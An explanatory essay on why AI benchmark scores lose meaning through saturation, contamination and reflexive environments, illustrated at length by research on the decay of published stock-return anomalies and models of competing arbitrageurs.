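# Why benchmarks of AI skill decay in adversarial and reflexive environments

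## What does a benchmark score measure, and why can it stop being true?

A benchmark is a fixed procedure meant to measure an AI system's skill. Developers run a model on a set of tasks and publish the percentage it completes successfully. Buyers, investors and regulators use that percentage to estimate how well the model will do on other work. The estimate is reasonable for many skills, but less reliable when other people can react to whoever does well. A trading signal earns less once other traders follow it, and a malware filter catches less once attackers have studied it. A score that was accurate on the day of the test can therefore become inaccurate even if the model stays the same, because people have changed what they do.

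### From a score to a claim about skill

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the ability someone wants to know about. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon.

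Drawing a useful conclusion from a score takes several steps, and any of them can fail. One is to generalize from the test's questions to the much larger set that the designers could have written. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. Another step is to infer an ability from performance on the questions. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of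 the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The last step is to infer future performance from present performance. A company that buys a model because of its score assumes the model will succeed next year on tasks that weren't in the test. Even if the test perfectly represents this year's tasks, the score supports that assumption only if the same answers still work next year, which depends on the kind of problem.

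### Four kinds of problem

Proving a theorem is the clearest case of a stationary problem, one whose rules and answers do not change because someone has solved it. AI systems settled many long-open mathematical problems in 2026, and once checked, such results remain true no matter how many people, including rivals, read or use them. The research organisation Epoch AI has built a benchmark on this property. FrontierMath: Open Problems collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but for which a computer program can evaluate a proposed solution (Epoch AI, *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026). Once a problem is solved, the first solver has taken the credit and the problem can no longer test discovery, but the answer is just as useful to anyone who needs it.

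Weather forecasters work in a drifting environment, one that changes over time for reasons unrelated to the solver. A model fitted to thirty years of storms may do worse as the climate warms, but predicting a storm does not change its course.

An adversarial environment contains an opponent who gains by making the solver fail and can change tactics to do so. In fraud detection, for example, if a bank blocks large card payments from new devices, thieves start making small ones. The old tactic becomes rare, so the bank's filter's record of catching it no longer predicts well how much theft it will stop.

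A reflexive environment changes because people act on a prediction or strategy, whether or not anyone means to defeat it. Suppose that certain shares tend to rise over the month after a good earnings report. Traders who learn of this signal buy on the first day, the price jumps on the first day, and little of the rise remains for anyone who buys on the second. None of these traders has any quarrel with the person who found the signal. (The thieves in the bank example are also reacting to a prediction, so adversarial environments are reflexive too, with the addition of an opponent who has a motive.)

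Most real work mixes these. In fraud detection, verifying a card number's check digit is arithmetic and will keep working. Spending habits drift with seasons and prices, while thieves adapt on purpose. Honest customers may split their next big purchase in two after the bank declines a payment, which changes the data even though they aren't trying to beat the filter. A single accuracy figure averages over all of this, so two filters with the same score can lose accuracy at very different rates, depending on how much of each score came from the arithmetic and how much from the current habits of thieves.

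Reflexivity can also make a prediction more accurate. The Black–Scholes–Merton model is a formula for the price of an option, which is the right to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The formula's mathematical derivation will not change, but whether it matches market prices depends on traders. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a 2003 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo in which the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Someone testing the formula against market prices could have seen its accuracy rise even though the formula stayed the same.

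### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists met this problem long before language models existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible. His central claim was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess, and thought the problem got worse with more people.

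In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that this claim was too strong, because a public forecast can come true despite the reactions it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, and it responds continuously (without jumps), its curve must cross the diagonal on which the two are equal. For example, suppose that a forecast of traffic at a fraction *f* of a road's capacity leads drivers to produce traffic of 0.8 − 0.6*f*. A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers and traffic reaches 0.68, but a forecast of 0.5 produces traffic of 0.5 and so comes true. It is unclear how often the argument applies, since *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors consider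 continuous reactions a poor description of society. Even where it does apply, the self-consistent forecast is accurate but of little help to a driver hoping for an empty road.

Robert Lucas made a narrower and more technical claim in 1976. Economists were fitting equations to past behaviour and using them to simulate new policies. But the equations summarise decisions that depend on people's expectations, which in turn depend on policy. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* therefore concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." The best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. In data from a period of steady average inflation, a statistician would find a stable relationship and might advise a government to raise output by accepting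 more inflation. Once people come to expect the higher inflation, the extra output disappears. Lucas thought that short-term forecasts mostly avoid this problem, and that economists have some hope of predicting the response to a policy rule that everyone understands.

Charles Goodhart's law comes from a remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship with incomes looked steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account, gives the Sydney version of the rule, which is that any pattern economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The evidence was that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The oil shock of 1973–74 could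 explain why relationships failed in general, but it is harder to see why it would affect the targeted measures most. Selection could account for some of this, since the measure that looked steadiest probably did so partly by chance. Goodhart described the law as a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation and lacking the deeper analysis behind Lucas's critique. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

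The broadest version comes from the investor George Soros. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from two propositions: people's views of their situation never match it perfectly, and those imperfect views change the situation through what people do. Whether "It is raining" is true doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's reply may then change the speaker's. Soros's version applies even without a published forecast, a policymaker or a target. It is much harder to test than the other three because it implies only that a pattern's future is uncertain, not that the pattern will collapse.

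An AI model that finds a trading signal is in something like Morgenstern's position, because nobody is trying to steer the market with the signal and the trouble comes from people believing it. A benchmark that developers train towards is closer to Goodhart's case. Lucas's account is the most useful of the four for predicting how people will respond, because in it they change their behaviour for reasons that an economist can model.

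### How a score loses its meaning

A benchmark score can become uninformative even if nobody outside the laboratory reacts to it. One way is saturation, where the best models score close together near the top of what the test can register. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the amount chance alone would typically move it. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

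That count depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 95% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 94%, counting only 100 questions gives the gap a standard error of about 3.2 points and the test an index of 0.91, which is classed as very highly saturated. Counting all 10,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points, so the same gap is clearly real. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

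Saturation can be a good sign, because on a valid test it may mean that models have mastered the task. When it is a problem, the remedy is a harder or larger test. Epoch AI considers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated. It suggests replacing such tests with tasks that are longer, visual, harder to grade, or beyond human experts.

Contamination is a different fault, in which test questions, or close paraphrases and translations of them, end up in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes, including scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts that work through the solutions, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people copy new benchmarks across the web so quickly that developers struggle to keep them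 out of later training sets.

Leaked test questions can raise a model's score substantially. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, though none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval along with their reference solutions, in one case including a typing error. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, 68.6, when every leaked item was marked wrong. This adjustment can overcorrect, because the model could presumably have solved some of those items without remembering them. It can also miss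 leaks, because the researchers counted only near-verbatim copies and not paraphrases. Still, the method alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 16.6 points, since two of the other models lost 1.5 or less.

Fresh questions fix contamination and recent data fix drift, at least for a while, but neither helps when the environment responds to the solver. Trading shows this most clearly because its results are measured in money. It also has its own terms for describing them. A backtest replays past data to see how a strategy would have done. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned, so a fund that made 12% when such exposure would have made 10% has an alpha of 2%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of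 that excess return, usually stated per year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Suppose an AI system finds a signal with an alpha of 40 basis points a month in a backtest on prices that were not in its training data. Its designers can test it on more unseen samples from the same years, and each will give about 40, because nobody was trading on the signal then. If rivals then adopt it and their buying pushes up the entry price by 30 basis points, the signal earns 10. More data from before the rivals arrived would make the estimate of 40 more precise but would not reveal the drop to 10. In general, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write, a model's error after deployment is its error on current data plus the change in error that its own deployment causes. An ordinary benchmark estimates the first term and provides no information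 about the second.

Response and drift are hard to tell apart because both appear as results that worsen over time. Lucas made the same distinction in a footnote, between shifts caused by new technology and shifts caused by people adapting. A disappointing year of live trading might mean that the economy has changed, that the backtest was lucky, or that other traders have entered the same trades. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know when outsiders learned of the strategy, so that they can compare its returns before and after that date.

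## What happens to a trading anomaly once it is published?

Between 1973 and 2016, economists published more than 200 anomalies, which are patterns in past prices or company data that predicted stock returns. One of the best known is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently beaten the market to keep beating it for some months. Each paper tested its pattern on data ending in a known month, and its publication date is also known. Anyone with the same data can therefore rebuild the strategy years later and compare its returns during the months the researchers studied, between the end of their data and publication, and after publication.

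### Ninety-seven predictors, before and after

McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (*Journal of Finance*, 2016) is the standard comparison of this kind. It covers 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies. Every month, McLean and Pontiff ranked US stocks on each predictor, bought the fifth that the original study had found to do best, and sold short the fifth it had found to do worst. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.) The strategy earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so market-wide moves largely cancel out. On average, the original study's data covered 323 months, publication came 56 months after that data ended, and another 156 months of data followed publication, up to 2013.

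Average returns in the three periods were 58.2, 40.2 and 26.4 basis points a month. To compare each predictor with its own past, McLean and Pontiff fitted the regression

*R*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁*S*ᵢₜ + *β*₂*P*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *R*ᵢₜ is the return of predictor *i* in month *t*, and *α*ᵢ is that predictor's starting level. *S*ᵢₜ equals 1 between the end of the original sample and publication, *P*ᵢₜ equals 1 after publication, and each is otherwise 0. The last term is noise. The estimate of *β*₁ was −15.0 basis points (standard error 7.7), and the estimate of *β*₂ was −33.7 (standard error 9.0). Both falls are measured from the in-sample level, so they should not be added together. Dividing them by the average in-sample return of 58.2 basis points gives a fall of 26% before publication and 58% after it. (Subtracting the simple averages gives falls of 18.0 and 31.8 basis points instead, presumably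 because predictors with long records count for more in the regression.) An investor with $100,000 long and $100,000 short in the average strategy would have made $582 a month in the original data and $245 after publication, before trading costs.

Splitting the record into three periods separates luck from traders' response to the paper. Suppose a researcher tries hundreds of worthless patterns and publishes the few with the best records. Those records are luck, and that luck ends with the sample. A worthless pattern would lose all 58.2 basis points at once, and a real pattern whose record was partly luck would lose that part at once, whether or not anybody had read about it. The decline between the end of the sample and publication should therefore contain all of the statistical bias. It may also include the effect of early trading, because fund managers read working papers and go to seminars,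 and those who trade on a paper before the journal appears reduce its returns. McLean and Pontiff therefore call 26% an upper bound on the bias. Bias cannot explain why the decline grows from 26% to 58% after publication, since its effect had already ended. They attribute the remaining 32 points to trading by people who learned of the pattern from the publication, and treat that figure as a lower bound.

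The 26% is an upper bound because of what it includes, but the estimate is imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that with gaps this short the test allows bias to be anywhere from 0% to 46% of the published return. They get a narrower range from *t*-statistics, which divide a strategy's average return by its standard error. If no pattern were real, a researcher would need about 16,000 attempts to find one with a *t*-statistic above 4, yet 74 of the 207 published predictors in their dataset exceed that value. Three separate reviews compare the *t*-statistics that researchers report with those that luck would produce, and estimate the bias at 10% to 15% of in-sample returns. If that is right, most of the 58% is a real change in what the strategies earn, though that change could be unrelated to publication.

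### Signs that traders arrived

Besides the lower returns, changes in trading volume and short selling suggest that traders acted on the papers. McLean and Pontiff found that trading volume in the stocks concerned was 18.7% higher after publication than in the original sample, after adjusting for the general growth of trading. In the original samples, short sellers had borrowed more of the stocks that a strategy sells than of the stocks it buys, a difference of 0.14% of the shares outstanding. After publication, this difference was 0.32 percentage points larger. About half of that increase had already happened between the end of the original samples and publication, which is consistent with some traders reading the papers early.

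The most convincing evidence that investors trade on published predictors is how the strategies' returns move together. Before publication, a predictor's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors (a regression coefficient of 0.75) and had no relation to those of published ones (−0.01). After publication, the coefficients were 0.07 for unpublished predictors and 0.64 for published ones. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this change, but funds buying and selling a whole collection of published strategies at the same time would produce it.

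McLean and Pontiff offer only slight evidence that publication prompts more arbitrage where costs are low. Arbitrage here means trading against a wrong price until it is no longer wrong, and it should work fastest in stocks that are cheap to trade. Predictors that mostly pick large, liquid stocks, or stocks with little risk of their own, did earn less than others after publication, but most of them had also earned less before it. Of six measures of how low arbitrage costs are, only the dollar value of trading went with a significantly larger *decline* after publication. High costs therefore seem to let mispricing persist both before and after publication.

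The decline was also uneven. Returns held up for the first year after the original sample and then dropped by more than 20 basis points. They stayed near that level for two years after publication, fell to about 41 and 43 points below the in-sample average in the third and fourth years, and recovered to about 21 below in the fifth. Each year has few observations, so the recovery may well be noise. A slow decline would make sense if traders take time to read a paper, test it and raise money.

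### Publication or the passage of time?

Computers were faster, hedge funds larger and trading cheaper in the months after publication, and these changes could also have lowered returns. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month, which cancels out any change that affects all strategies equally. On this comparison, returns fell from their in-sample level by 17.9 basis points before publication and 31.0 after it. The extra fall at publication is 13.1 basis points rather than 18.7, or 23% of the in-sample return rather than 32%.

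That comparison is limited because cheaper trading probably does not affect all strategies equally. It helps only people who know what to trade. If costs fall and traders use the saving to exploit strategies they have read about, published predictors will decline more than unpublished ones, and the regression's estimate of the publication effect will include the whole difference.

*What Drives Anomaly Decay?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) attributes most of the decay to cheaper trading. By April 2001, US exchanges had switched from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The paper studies about 200 anomalies whose average return peaked at 1.6% a month in 2000 and was 0.3% two decades later. Its regression attributes 0.14 percentage points of that 1.3-point fall (11%) to publication, 0.80 points (61%)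 to the switch to cents, and the remaining 28% to general changes in the market.

Those shares have two problems. First, they are measured from 2000, the best year on record for these strategies. In the original samples the strategies had averaged about 0.60% a month, and against that baseline a publication effect of 0.14 is 23%, not 11%. (Some of the 0.14 must reflect luck in the original samples that did not continue, because Brogaard and colleagues compared the months after publication with all the months before it, including those samples.) Second, the estimate of 0.80 for the switch to cents rests on very little data, though it is the largest share of a twenty-year decline. The regression also removes each year's average return, and only 2001 has months on both sides of the switch, so the estimate comes from comparing one part of that year with another. Cheaper trading may still be the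 main cause, but this regression is not good evidence for the 61% figure.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, rescaled 199 published predictors so that each earned 100 basis points a month in its original sample. For predictors that the original papers had not explained as a reward for risk, returns fell by 25 basis points after the sample period and by another 21 after publication. The standard error on the 21 is 12, so the publication effect is not clearly different from zero. When Chen and colleagues replaced the publication variable with one for all months after 2004, the regression attributed a fall of 60 basis points to those months and no longer showed a fall after the sample period. The post-sample and post-2004 months overlap so much for these predictors that a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to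 the other.

### Patterns that nobody had published

Chen and colleagues' main experiment is a harder test of the idea that publication erodes an anomaly's returns. They built 29,315 accounting ratios by dividing one item in company accounts by another or by scaling its yearly change, with no theory about which should matter. For each published predictor, they selected every ratio with a *t*-statistic above 2 over that predictor's original sample, about 6,000 on average. Nearly all of these must be patterns that no journal had described. After the samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the selected ratios kept 51%.

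If publication were the main cause, the published predictors should have lost much more than the mined ratios, but the declines were similar. One possible explanation is that traders who act on a published signal also reduce the returns to near-copies of it. The strongest mined ratios did fall into familiar families such as investment, share issuance and accruals (the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash). The mined ratios' original returns may also have owed more to luck, in which case the similar declines could have different causes. Even so, the result means that researchers cannot treat the average decline of published anomalies as the effect of publication.

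It also doesn't show that the decline is mostly luck. As a check, Chen and colleagues sorted companies by the letters of their stock-market ticker symbols, which could predict returns only by luck. Ticker strategies with a *t*-statistic above 2 earned about zero once the sample ended. By contrast, accounting ratios built from the 20 items that had worked best between 1963 and 1980 kept their full return, on average, from 1981 to 2004, and earned only about 40% of it after that. Returns due to luck would have disappeared in 1981, so something in the market must have changed much later, after academics had written about most of these themes and trading had become cheap and electronic.

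There is no sign that returns last longer when they are explained by risk. In theory they should, because a strategy that earns its return by bearing a risk other investors want to avoid still bears that risk after it becomes widely known. Yet the 36 predictors that the original papers explained by risk lost about 71% of their returns after the sample period, compared with 42% for the rest, though the difference is only marginally significant.

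### Thirty-nine markets

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, rebuilt 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets with data from 1980 to 2015 and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. The average return there fell by 38% after the original sample and by 62% after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figures. In the other 38 markets, the change after publication ranged from a fall of 19% to a rise of 42%, depending on how Jacobs and Müller grouped the countries and weighted the stocks. A decline caused by readers might be expected in those markets too, since investors there can read the same American journals.

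Foreign returns are good evidence that the patterns are mostly real. The original researchers found the great majority of them by searching American data, so lucky finds in that search did not inflate foreign returns from later years. Those returns were still about two-thirds as large as the American returns in the original samples.

The result also shows that publication does little unless somebody has the money and the access to act on it. A fund in Frankfurt can read the *Journal of Finance* as easily as one in New York, yet anomalies in German shares stayed profitable. Jacobs and Müller infer that barriers between national markets keep arbitrage money out of most of them. As evidence, they report that when they limited the comparison to stocks above the New York Stock Exchange's median size and to anomalies that had been similarly profitable in the United States and abroad, foreign returns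 fell by 25% to 38% after publication, while American returns fell by 76% to 82%. However, the foreign fall was statistically significant in only three of their twelve tests on matched anomalies.

They also attribute most of the fall in American returns *before* publication to arbitrage, partly because foreign returns did not fall at that point. This inference is less convincing. Luck in a search of American data would not have raised foreign returns, so foreign returns would not be expected to fall when the American sample ended, whether the American fall came from luck or from early traders.

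### Can anyone tell which anomalies will decay?

Another way to separate the causes is to predict each anomaly's loss of Sharpe ratio from facts known beforehand, as Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) tried to do in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in loss between anomalies, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the loss. Signs of overfitting, or tuning the pattern to accidents in the data, explained another 15%. The signs were the number of operations in the anomaly's formula and two measures of how much its record depended on a few extreme observations. Measures of how easily arbitrageurs could trade the anomaly explained very little of the remaining variation.

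That favours overfitting over arbitrage, but less strongly than it appears from the figures. The year of publication is the best predictor of the decline, and it fits both explanations because later researchers may have had to search harder for something new, and later traders may have responded faster. More than half of the variation remains unexplained. The method also measures only differences between anomalies. If hedge funds took half the return from every published strategy, arbitrage would explain half of the average decline but none of the variation.

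A declining Sharpe ratio is not enough to identify crowding (too many traders holding the same positions), because changes in volatility, trading costs, the reward for risk or the mix of stocks can also cause the decline. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, shows how an analyst can be misled by fitting a smooth curve to a strategy's declining ratio and treating any shortfall below the curve as a sign of crowding and a warning of losses. The paper considers a model with no traders, in which returns are pure noise and the worst tenth of months count as crashes. Crashes are 1.6 times as common in months when the trailing 36-month Sharpe ratio is negative, merely because the 36 months include the crash itself, which lowers the ratio. The ratio does not help predict crashes in the following month. On US data for eight strategies from 2015 to 2024, adding the shortfall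 to a simple forecasting model made its crash forecasts slightly worse.

### What is left

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, updated the record and asked what a manager of ordinary-sized stocks could have earned. They split the data on about 200 published anomalies at the end of 2005 and repeated the calculation using only the largest companies, which together make up 90% of the market's value. This excludes the smallest stocks, where a large fund cannot trade much without moving the price.

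| Median return, basis points a month | Through 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 48 | 19 |
| Without the smallest stocks | 26 | 7 |

Only part of the drop from 48 to 7 basis points is decay. The difference between 48 and 26 comes from excluding tiny companies. Published returns had always depended heavily on them, and a fund that could not trade them never earned the other 22 basis points. The decay is the drop from 48 to 19 with tiny companies included, or from 26 to 7 without them. It is proportionally larger among the bigger stocks (73% against 60%), as one would expect if arbitrageurs work mainly where trading is cheap.

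Investors may be unable to earn even the 7. Chen and Welch cite earlier work in which trading costs brought the average anomaly's return after 2005 to about −1 basis point a month, counting all stocks. They also tested whether the best survivors were just lucky. If every anomaly earned nothing, chance would give their *t*-statistics a variance of about 1, and the actual variance among the larger stocks was 1.09. By their formula, real differences account for 1 − 1/1.09, or about 8%, of that variance, which shrinks the best anomaly's return from 66 basis points to 6. This adjustment assumes that the typical anomaly earns nothing. Shrinking towards the average anomaly's return instead leaves the best one at 13 and the median at about 8. So the data are almost no help in choosing between anomalies, but they do not show that the average return is exactly zero.

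Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real but have been "traded away" in the stocks that matter to large investors. Their table compares the periods before and after 2005, so it cannot show which of the changes around that time was responsible. It also covers only the strategies as originally published. Funds that combine many signals with machine learning, or use data that others lack, may have done better.

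The average American predictor in McLean and Pontiff's study lost 58% of its return, and the causes can be roughly separated. Luck and overfitting probably account for 10 to 15 of the 58 percentage points, or at most 26 if they explain the entire fall before publication. That leaves about 45 points of real change. Traders learning from publication perhaps accounts for 20 of those. The same-month comparison gives 23 and Chen and colleagues' regression gives 21, though given the standard errors, 10 or 30 would not be surprising. The other 25 or so come from cheaper trading and from traders who acted before publication, and no study has convincingly separated those two causes.

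Overfitted returns came from luck and were never available to traders, whereas a fall in trading costs moves prices only once somebody who knows the pattern trades on it. Most of the 45 points therefore probably reflect a response by traders, even where the publication date had little to do with it. More testing on data from before 2006 could have exposed the overfitting, but not the later fall in trading costs from 26 basis points to 7 in larger stocks.

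## Why does an edge shrink when others find it, and where does it stop?

Buying an underpriced share raises its price, so traders who exploit an edge also shrink it. A small model, which applies the textbook account of competition between a few firms to a single share, gives the rate at which the edge shrinks and shows why some of it normally remains.

### A model of competing traders

Suppose that a share trades at *M* below its true value, that the price will soon correct itself, and that each unit bought in the meantime raises the price by *L*. The *n* traders who know this each choose how much to buy, and all of them pay the price that results from their combined purchases. If trader *i* buys *q*ᵢ and the total is *Q*, the mispricing left is *M* − *LQ*, and the trader earns

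*q*ᵢ(*M* − *LQ*)

Buying one more unit earns the trader *M* − *LQ*, but it also raises the price of every unit in the order by *L*, which costs *Lq*ᵢ. The trader therefore stops buying when *M* − *LQ* = *Lq*ᵢ. All *n* traders face the same condition, so each buys the same amount *q*, and replacing *Q* with *nq* gives *q* = *M*/(*L*(*n* + 1)). The remaining mispricing is *M*/(*n* + 1), and each trader earns *M*²/(*L*(*n* + 1)²).

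For example, let *M* be 100 basis points, and let each $1 million of buying raise the price by 1 basis point.

| Traders | Each buys | Mispricing left, basis points | Each earns | Together they earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 50 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | $20 million | 20 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| 9 | $10 million | 10 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| 19 | $5 million | 5 | $2,500 | $47,500 |

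A single trader stops halfway, because buying more would raise the cost of the first $50 million by more than it would earn. Nine traders leave only 10 basis points of the edge. Each earns 4% of what the single trader earned, and together they earn 36%. The total falls because each trader considers how their buying raises the price of their own order, but not how it raises the price of the other eight.

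A backtest on prices from before anyone used the signal would show 100 basis points, but even a trader with no rivals earns only 50 on a full-sized position.

*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026) adds risk to the same set-up by penalizing the variance of each trader's holdings. With one share, if the coefficient on this penalty equals the price impact, one trader leaves a mispricing of 67 basis points and nine leave 18. The penalty slows the decline, but the mispricing still approaches zero as more traders arrive.

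### The cost of finding the signal

Finding the signal takes data, staff and computers. Suppose this costs each trader $10,000 per opportunity, and nine traders break even. A tenth would earn $8,264 before costs and lose $1,736 after them, so entry stops with 10 basis points of mispricing left. An outsider who measured those 10 basis points might mistake them for an opportunity the market had missed.

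In general, if research costs *F*, entry stops when *M*²/(*L*(*n* + 1)²) = *F*. This leaves a mispricing of √(*LF*), which doesn't depend on the original error *M*. An error of 200 basis points would attract 19 traders instead of nine, but the remaining mispricing would still be 10 basis points. If better software cut the cost of research by three quarters, to $2,500, the remaining mispricing would halve to 5 basis points.

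Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), reached a similar result by a different mechanism, in which the price reveals some of what informed traders know. In their model, the return on a risky asset is *θ* + *ε*. A trader can learn *θ* by paying *c*, and nobody can learn *ε*. When *θ* is high, informed traders buy and the price rises, so traders who haven't paid can treat a high price as a sign that *θ* is high. The sign is unreliable because the asset's supply also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that little is for sale.

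As more traders pay for information, paying becomes less worthwhile, because everyone else can infer more of that information from the price and fewer uninformed traders are left to profit from. Traders keep switching until paying and not paying are equally attractive, at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

Without the random supply, this process would have no equilibrium. Traders could infer *θ* exactly from the price, so any informed trader could stop paying for information and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing about *θ*, and paying would be worthwhile again. A competitive market therefore can't last if its prices reflect all costly information, because nobody would have a reason to pay for that information.

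The model also gives the size of the gap. Let *a* be traders' aversion to risk, and let *k* be the variance of *θ* divided by the variance of *ε*. When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in *θ* that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*k*

If *k* = 1 and *ac* = 0.05, this is 10.5%, and halving the cost of information reduces it to 5.1%. The amount of random supply does not appear in the formula. More random supply makes the price less informative for a given number of informed traders, but it also attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel exactly, much as *M* drops out of the simpler model. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for normally distributed returns and one form of risk aversion, and could not find a general proof.

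When information is very cheap in their model, almost everyone buys it and ends up with the same beliefs, so they have little reason to trade with each other.

Competition can also stop early because a signal may fade before a trader has enough evidence that it is real. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (Bonacorsi, 2026) models traders who want no more than a 5% chance of adopting a worthless signal and at least a 90% chance of adopting a real one. To meet those standards, a signal that starts with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and decays exponentially needs a half-life of about three years. Rivals shorten a signal's life until it is close to this limit. If research is free, *N* equal rivals leave 1/*N* of the excess over the limit, and they leave more if research is costly. The limit would be lower for a trader who had good reasons to believe in the signal before testing it, since the model counts only evidence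 gathered while the signal is fading.

### Signals that look like noise

Competition also changes the data that later traders learn from. In *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* (Capital Gains, 2026), the finance writer Byrne Hobart describes a clumsy seller whose orders would push a share down 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern starts buying when the share is down 0.5%, expecting a partial recovery over the next few days. The price record now shows a small dip on heavy volume, after which the share slightly outperforms the market. Anyone who later studies such orders will find that they barely move the price and may dismiss them as noise, even though another trader is using them as a signal.

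The same thing happens in the model of competing traders. If nine traders are already at work, the mispricing in the data is 10 basis points, and a machine-learning system trained on those data would have no direct way to detect that it would be 100 without those traders. This matters if they leave, because the mispricing then returns to a size that never appeared in the data.

A trader who worries about being copied may exploit only part of an edge. Hobart compares a signal that earns $1 million a year and has a 50% annual chance of being copied with one that is traded more gently, earns $500,000 a year and has a 20% chance. If the copier arrives at the end of a year and takes all the profit from then on, the first signal lasts two years on average and earns $2 million, while the second lasts five years and earns $2.5 million. Trading gently to avoid being copied can therefore keep a price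 wrong for longer than research costs alone would.

### Arbitrage with other people's money

In the models so far, traders can always hold a position until the price corrects. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked what happens when traders depend on clients who can withdraw their money. The clients don't understand the strategy and judge it by its results. If the mispricing grows, they see a loss and can't tell whether the trader was unlucky or incompetent.

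Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example with an asset that is certain to be worth 1 at the end of three periods. In the first period, pessimistic traders would push the price down to 0.7. Arbitrageurs have 0.2 to invest, and if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%, they invest all of it, which raises the price to 0.9. In the second period the pessimism deepens, and without arbitrage the price would be 0.6. The arbitrageurs have lost money, and their clients withdraw some of what remains, so each 1% loss reduces the funds by 1.2%. This leaves 0.1636 to invest, which raises the price to 0.7636.

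Anyone who buys at 0.7636 is certain to earn 31%, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 0.9 and waited. Yet the arbitrageurs "bail out of the market when opportunities are the best," as Shleifer and Vishny put it. They hold about 3.6% fewer shares than before because they had to sell to repay clients.

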